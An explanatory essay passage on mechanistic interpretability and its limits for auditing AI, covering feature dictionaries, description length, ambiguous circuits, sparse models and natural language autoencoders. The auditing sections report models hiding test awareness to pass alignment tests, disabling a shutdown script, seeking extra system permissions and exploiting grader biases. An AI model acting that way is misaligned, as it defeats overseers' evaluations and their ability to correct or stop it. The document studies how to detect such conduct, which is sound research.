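With m concepts and two roles, a sparse autoencoder would tend to find 2m directions. It would list "duck on top" and "duck underneath" as unrelated features, although a single matrix connects the features for one role to those for the other. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. Echo features may explain why the best direction for detecting something is not always the best one for changing behaviour. If one copy of "toxic" describes the current word and another the previous word, both may help a probe detect toxicity, but they may affect the next word differently. It is not yet known whether language models produce many echo features.

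The seven cases support the weak claim more than the strong one. Claude's intermediate results, such as "spider", are directions with recognisable labels. But in the athlete lookup, researchers found few meaningful features between the name and the sport. Line breaking poses a different problem for the hypothesis, because a list of understandable features for the character count leaves out the curve that connects them.

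### Measuring the length of a description

Lillicrap and Kording's idea of compactness can be measured in bits. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the number needed to correct the rule's errors. A rule shortens the description only if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves.

Take a simplified version of the modular-addition network, with 100 neurons at one frequency. Each neuron raises or lowers the scores of 113 possible answers, so there are 11,300 contributions. Listing each with 8 bits of precision takes 90,400 bits. Now suppose that the contributions approximately follow a wave, so that a neuron with size s and phase φ contributes

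s · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c. Allow 200 bits for the formula and the frequency, and 8 bits each for every neuron's size and phase. The rule then takes 1,800 bits.

If the rule explains 95% of the variance in the contributions, the remaining errors have a twentieth of the original variance. For values with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this saves ½ log₂ 20 ≈ 2.2 bits per number. Restoring all 11,300 contributions to full precision therefore still takes about 5.8 bits each.

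| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every contribution listed separately | 90,400 |
| Wave rule plus corrections to full precision | about 67,800 |
| Wave rule without corrections | 1,800 |
| Wave rule with equal sizes and evenly spaced phases, without corrections | about 220 |

So a rule that explains 95% of the variance shortens an exact description by only a quarter. Without corrections for its errors, the rule is 50 times shorter than the list. The relevant figure depends on the description's purpose. In the real network, the cosine formula gives every right answer without corrections, so someone who wants to know how the network adds can ignore the remaining 5%, but someone who wants to predict the exact scores after an edit to the weights has to account for it.

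Whether a short description exists also depends on what is being described. The 300-byte list of 1,500 athletes' sports doesn't describe the neurons. A table of how strongly each of the 50,000 neurons responds to each athlete would take about 75 megabytes at 8 bits per entry. Researchers found no rule that shortens this table much while still describing the neurons.

A list of features also gets long quickly when measured in bits. Picking one feature out of 34 million, the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, takes about 25 bits. If 300 features are active at a token and each needs another 8 bits for its strength, describing one activation vector takes up to about 10,000 bits. This total does not include descriptions of what the features mean or how they affect one another.

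A short description can still be hard to understand. A compressed file is unreadable, and Lillicrap and Kording point out that the smaller networks produced by compression are no easier to understand than the originals. A description's length also depends on what the reader already knows, since "a sum of five cosines" is brief only for someone familiar with cosines. Counting bits is therefore most useful for comparing descriptions in the same language, such as two dictionaries of different sizes.

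### Several explanations that all fit

Even a short, understandable description may not be the only one that fits a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit one very small network. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits by testing which subsets of the network still compute XOR when everything else is absent, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in ways consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network that, when changed, behave like an algorithm's intermediate values. This gave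 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

In further networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, but the effect levelled off after about four gates. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them down to one either.

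It is unusually easy to fit an explanation to these networks because two binary inputs have only four combinations. The criterion is also lenient, since a circuit counts as perfect if it gives the right answers on its own. The six weight pieces that predict "her" nearly met this criterion, yet failed when an optimiser chose which other pieces to remove. Stricter tests would eliminate many of the 45,543 interpretations, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the problem can persist with more varied inputs.

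*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that even interventions cannot establish which algorithm a network uses without further assumptions. Researchers often test an algorithm by translating a network's activations into the algorithm's variables, replacing one variable with its value from another run, translating back, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every output. Roughly, the translation can then handle each input separately and rearrange the activations so that the algorithm passes.

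Their experiments show that such translations can be found in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the algorithm passed the test perfectly on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The translation worked on sentences it was not trained on, so it had apparently learned part of the task itself.

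With linear translations, the algorithm came close to passing only on a fully trained model. As training progressed, simpler nonlinear translations also became sufficient. This suggests that training brings the model closer to the algorithm, and that the complexity of the translation needed is evidence of how close they are. One could count the translation as part of the description, so that a complicated translation would make the explanation longer. Sutter and colleagues mention similar earlier proposals for probes, but note that researchers never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly, which may be false.

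There are also theoretical reasons to expect less ambiguity. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines results according to which networks trained to classify data recover the underlying features up to a linear mixture, and sparse coding can then separate them. This makes it more plausible that, under suitable conditions, there is a right list of features to find. But even if that list were unique, there could still be more than one account of how the network computes with those features.

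Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but predict the same results, without considering this a failure. The comparison holds only if the explanations agree on everything we want to predict. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both add correctly, but they predict different scores when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of a circle. When two explanations fit the existing data, it is useful to test a case where their predictions differ.

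### Errors and accidental connections

All these difficulties arise even with a perfectly accurate list of features, and no such list exists for any language model. The largest list for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, a remainder that researchers call "dark matter".

The autoencoder's reconstruction error probably has several sources. Some features may be too rare for the autoencoder to have learned them. When it has only a few features along a curve, it makes a small error on any activation that falls between them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe information that a search for meaningful directions might miss even in principle. A network could mark two tokens as related by giving both the same arbitrary tag, like a reference number. The tag's value would mean nothing by itself, so the relation could be found only by comparing the two tokens.

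The unexplained share of the variance does not show how much of the computation is missing. In the experiments on Claude's silent reasoning, the wordlike part of a concept's vector accounted for only about 10–15% of its variance but affected the answer far more than the rest did. An unexplained 35% could likewise contain almost nothing important or most of a mechanism. Testing this requires running the model on the reconstruction. When Anthropic ran such a test with transcoders, the next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts.

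Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but that alone does not make the explanation better. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector in the data would have no error on that data and would explain nothing. A new feature shortens the total description only if it saves more bits in correcting the error than it adds to the list of features.

Researchers can calculate the weight from one feature to another by following it through the model's weight matrices, but when features share dimensions, some of these weights exist only because of the overlap. For example, the pentagon network's task is to copy each of five features to the matching output, which needs five connections. Because every feature direction overlaps with every other, there are 25 weights between features and outputs. With directions of length 1, the five useful weights are 1, ten others are about 0.31 and the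 last ten are about −0.81. The weight of −0.81 from feature 1 to output 3 is a by-product of fitting five directions into a plane, but a researcher who saw it might conclude that the network uses feature 1 to suppress feature 3.

In larger spaces, these interference weights become smaller but far more numerous. Suppose a layer copies 10,000 features that have random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Each output has one useful weight of 1 and 9,999 accidental ones, typically about 0.03 in size. The squares of the accidental weights add up to about 10, compared with 1 for the useful weight. But if only 20 other features are active at once, the total interference is only about 0.14, so the layer works well. Its weights look mostly like noise because nearly all of them connect features that are rarely active together.

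Interference weights make it harder to read a network like a program, with one meaningful weight between each pair of features. Attribution graphs avoid most of these weights by including only features that are active on one prompt, but each graph describes only that prompt. A description that holds for all prompts has to separate useful weights from accidental ones. A weight's size doesn't reliably distinguish them, since a useful connection can be weak. Interference also affects the output slightly, so an account that leaves it out can explain the mechanism well and still predict the output imperfectly.

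### Learning unfamiliar concepts

When part of a network has a meaning unfamiliar to people, they may still be able to learn it. The clearest evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

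*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that simple probes can detect many human chess concepts in the network, although it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activations that distinguishes good plans from worse ones. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and an inferior line from its search. They then looked for the sparsest v that satisfies

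v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the better and the worse line. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

This gave many candidates, which they filtered in two ways. First, a concept had to be teachable to a machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, a concept had to be new. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its direction better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

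The grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
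| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. After studying this concept, the grandmaster got two of four puzzles correct, up from none of four.

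Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the data don't support a stronger claim. Each grandmaster saw different concepts, and each result rests on about four puzzles before and four after. Some puzzles may have been easier than others. The grandmasters may also have learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero in general, although Schut and colleagues think players at this level look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations.

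It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They saw no names or definitions for the concepts, which Schut and colleagues found hard to describe without oversimplifying. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element in the two puzzles they discuss in detail may not be immediately clear. People can apparently start to use an unfamiliar concept before anyone can put it into words, as chess players often do with patterns they learn from examples. But this works only if the examples have something in common. The method selected directions that helped another network with new positions, whereas knowing some of the few unrelated athletes a neuron responds to would not help anyone predict the next one.

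## What this means for checking AI systems

How much the gaps in an explanation matter depends on what an auditor wants to conclude from it. To notice a warning sign, the auditor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the problem, and can ignore the rest of the network. But to show that a model has no hidden aim, the auditor has to know what the unexplained part does, or at least how much it could do.

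### Claims that need a complete account

| Claim | What it requires | Can a partial account be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This conversation contains a warning sign | A signal that usually accompanies the problem | Yes |
| This training data caused that behaviour | A hypothesis and independent evidence for it | Yes |
| Removing this feature will make the model safer | Knowledge of the feature's other uses | Sometimes |
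| No input will trigger a hidden behaviour | A complete account, or a limit on the effects of whatever it leaves out | No |

*The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, describes a case of the third kind from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes took risky actions to gain more permissions on the computer running it, and features for security risks were active when it did. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they also helped it decide against risky actions.

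The last claim in the table is the hardest to support, partly because faithfulness scores are averages. Suppose an account recovers 96% of a model's average performance, and the model behaves harmfully on the one input in 100,000 that contains a certain phrase. If the account fails completely on these inputs, its score falls by only about 0.001 percentage points. Even an account that recovered 99.99% could miss all of them, because they would make up only a tenth of what it failed to recover. Testing on random inputs hardly helps, since it takes about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including the phrase even once, while an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time.

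A warning signal can be useful even if it misses some cases. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse, and a probe flags 60% of these and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 60 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so reviewers can find most of the misuse by reading 1,059 conversations. But the probe misses the other 40 harmful conversations, so the absence of a flag does not show that a conversation is harmless.

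### An audit that changed a conclusion

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an audit in which researchers changed their conclusion about a model while understanding little of how it worked. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on it and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

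Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represents test awareness. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the measured rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not give better results than this simple comparison.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour may not be 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, and it could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail in a test designed to tempt it. But the audit showed that the 0% was poor evidence of how the model would behave outside tests.

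Anthropic ran a similar check on Claude Mythos Preview. *The Story So Far* reports that a probe detected test awareness 8–17% of the time. Suppressing that awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. According to the overview, nobody knows how much of the awareness the suppression removed.

### What interpretability is for

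Researchers disagree about whether such partial successes are enough, and whether complete explanations are worth pursuing. In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that reverse engineering is the wrong goal. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise.

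Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor track record of interpretability methods. For example, one popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but its results barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to general traits such as honesty, and adjust those patterns directly.

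Their point about unusual cases is strong, as the 96% example illustrates. But it also counts against their alternative, since researchers find a pattern for honesty from a limited set of examples, and that pattern may fail on others. Their point about size is weaker, because it makes a one-paragraph description of an entire model implausible, but not a short description of one behaviour, such as how boundary heads compare a character count with a line width.

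In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) takes a middle position. He expects interpretability to be a useful layer of defence but not to provide high reliability, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks it seems extremely hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuit, because researchers could always have missed one, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He used to believe that interpretability could realistically provide high reliability, because a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processes. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either.

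Unreliable checks can still work well together. If behavioural tests and an internal probe each miss 20% of problems, together they miss only 4% when their failures are independent, but 20% when they miss the same problems. An internal check is therefore most valuable when it catches problems that the other checks miss.

In the discussion of Nanda's post, one reader suggested running only the part of the model that people understand. The reader argued that if this part made up 99.9% of the model, a deceptive circuit in the remaining 0.1% could do no harm. One reply said that existing explanations capture about 20–50% of even the tiny parts they address. Another objection was that the exact strengths of features could carry information that nobody has understood, so even the part people think they understand might not be safe.

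Later in 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had once tried to explain the athlete lookup neuron by neuron, gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now judges methods by practical tests, such as whether they can uncover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but learned little about their usefulness from lower reconstruction error. It learned more by testing whether probes built on sparse features worked better on new kinds of data, and found that they mostly did not.

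The team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Practical tests can also mislead, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that improving the score tends to replace understanding as the goal.

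Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defends a more ambitious aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model. He expected this within 5–10 years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that extremely capable systems might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027, and that a deceptive system's behaviour would not reveal the deception.

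Amodei's stated goal is to detect most problems in a model, which would not prove that it has none, so his position is closer to Nanda's than it may seem. Nanda edited his post after realising that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a sharper contrast between Nanda's approach and that of OpenAI's Leo Gao, who defends trying to fully understand networks from the bottom up.

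The debate was still open in 2026, but researchers were using a wider range of methods. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations, and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. *The Story So Far* reports that the field is starting to feel exciting again after researchers gave up hope of a single technique that would solve everything. Anthropic's researchers continued to study mechanisms but also began to audit models with a tool that does not explain mechanisms.

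### Training models with few connections

One response to distributed computation is to discourage it during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections, it is hard to spread a computation over many neurons.

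For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task while everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same training loss. One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string of text with the right quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

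An explanation can reveal unusual cases as well as miss them. Another circuit decides whether a list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would exceed it with an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens would average only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and Gao and colleagues found that it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

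Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

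Gao and colleagues studied an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest training sparse partners for narrow but important areas such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

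### Describing activations in plain language

Another approach leaves the computation distributed and trains a language model to describe its intermediate results. In a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, two copies of a model work together. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a short text z. The reconstructor, AR, then tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared error

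‖h − AR(z)‖².

The verbalizer gets a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions. Both copies first train on Claude's summaries of ordinary text. In some early runs without this step, the texts became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The reconstructor can recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations from the finished texts. But training rewards only reconstruction, and many of the details in the texts are false. For example, a text for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. A reader can check that detail against the passage, but nobody can directly check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

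Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to judge which of the verbalizer's claims to trust. General themes were right more often than specific details, and true claims were more likely to recur at several nearby tokens. Removing true claims from a text also harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction quality only slightly, so there is little sign that they contain a hidden code. The verbalizer could still infer things that the activation does not contain, because it is a capable language model.

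The verbalizer's descriptions are therefore most useful as hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it, which suggested that the model had wrongly inferred the user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

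The texts also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they indicated test awareness in more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. The measured rate rose when researchers strengthened the model's representation of being in a test and fell when they weakened it. It also tended to fall when prompts were more realistic. But on the blackmail test, the method found less test awareness than the model expressed in its output, apparently because the researchers had examined only 50 tokens from each long response.

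In another experiment, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, then had AI agents work out why it behaved strangely. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is evidence that natural language autoencoders can find a hidden aim, but a failure to find one would be much weaker evidence that none exists.

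Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Like the Jacobian lens, the method does not explain how the model computed the activation.

### Limiting what the unexplained part can do

A safety guarantee might not require understanding the whole network if researchers could prove a limit on the effect of the unexplained part. Suppose that, according to a partial explanation, a safe answer scores 10 points higher than an unsafe one, and the unexplained part can change each score by at most 3 points. The safe answer then still leads by at least 4 points. If the unexplained part could change each score by 6 points, the unsafe answer might win.

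*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for such limits with renormalisation, a framework physicists use to describe systems at different levels of detail. A renormalisation step averages over the finest details, then adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still gives the right large-scale predictions. Repeating this shows which details matter. If each step halves a detail's influence, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps, whereas an influence that grows by 10% per step reaches about 2.6 times its original size, so the description has to include that detail.

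In physics, distance or energy usually provides a natural scale for this process. The right scale for a language model is less clear. One candidate is the length of text over which a property stays the same, since a topic may last for pages while a grammatical detail matters for only a few words. Greenspan and colleagues set out a research agenda rather than a working guarantee, and they do not claim that networks strictly follow the physical theory.

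A hidden behaviour that depends on one rare phrase would be a difficult test, because a very small detail would have a large effect. Useful limits on error are hard to prove even for much simpler networks. For networks that do modular addition, the limits Yip and colleagues proved were far looser than the errors they measured.
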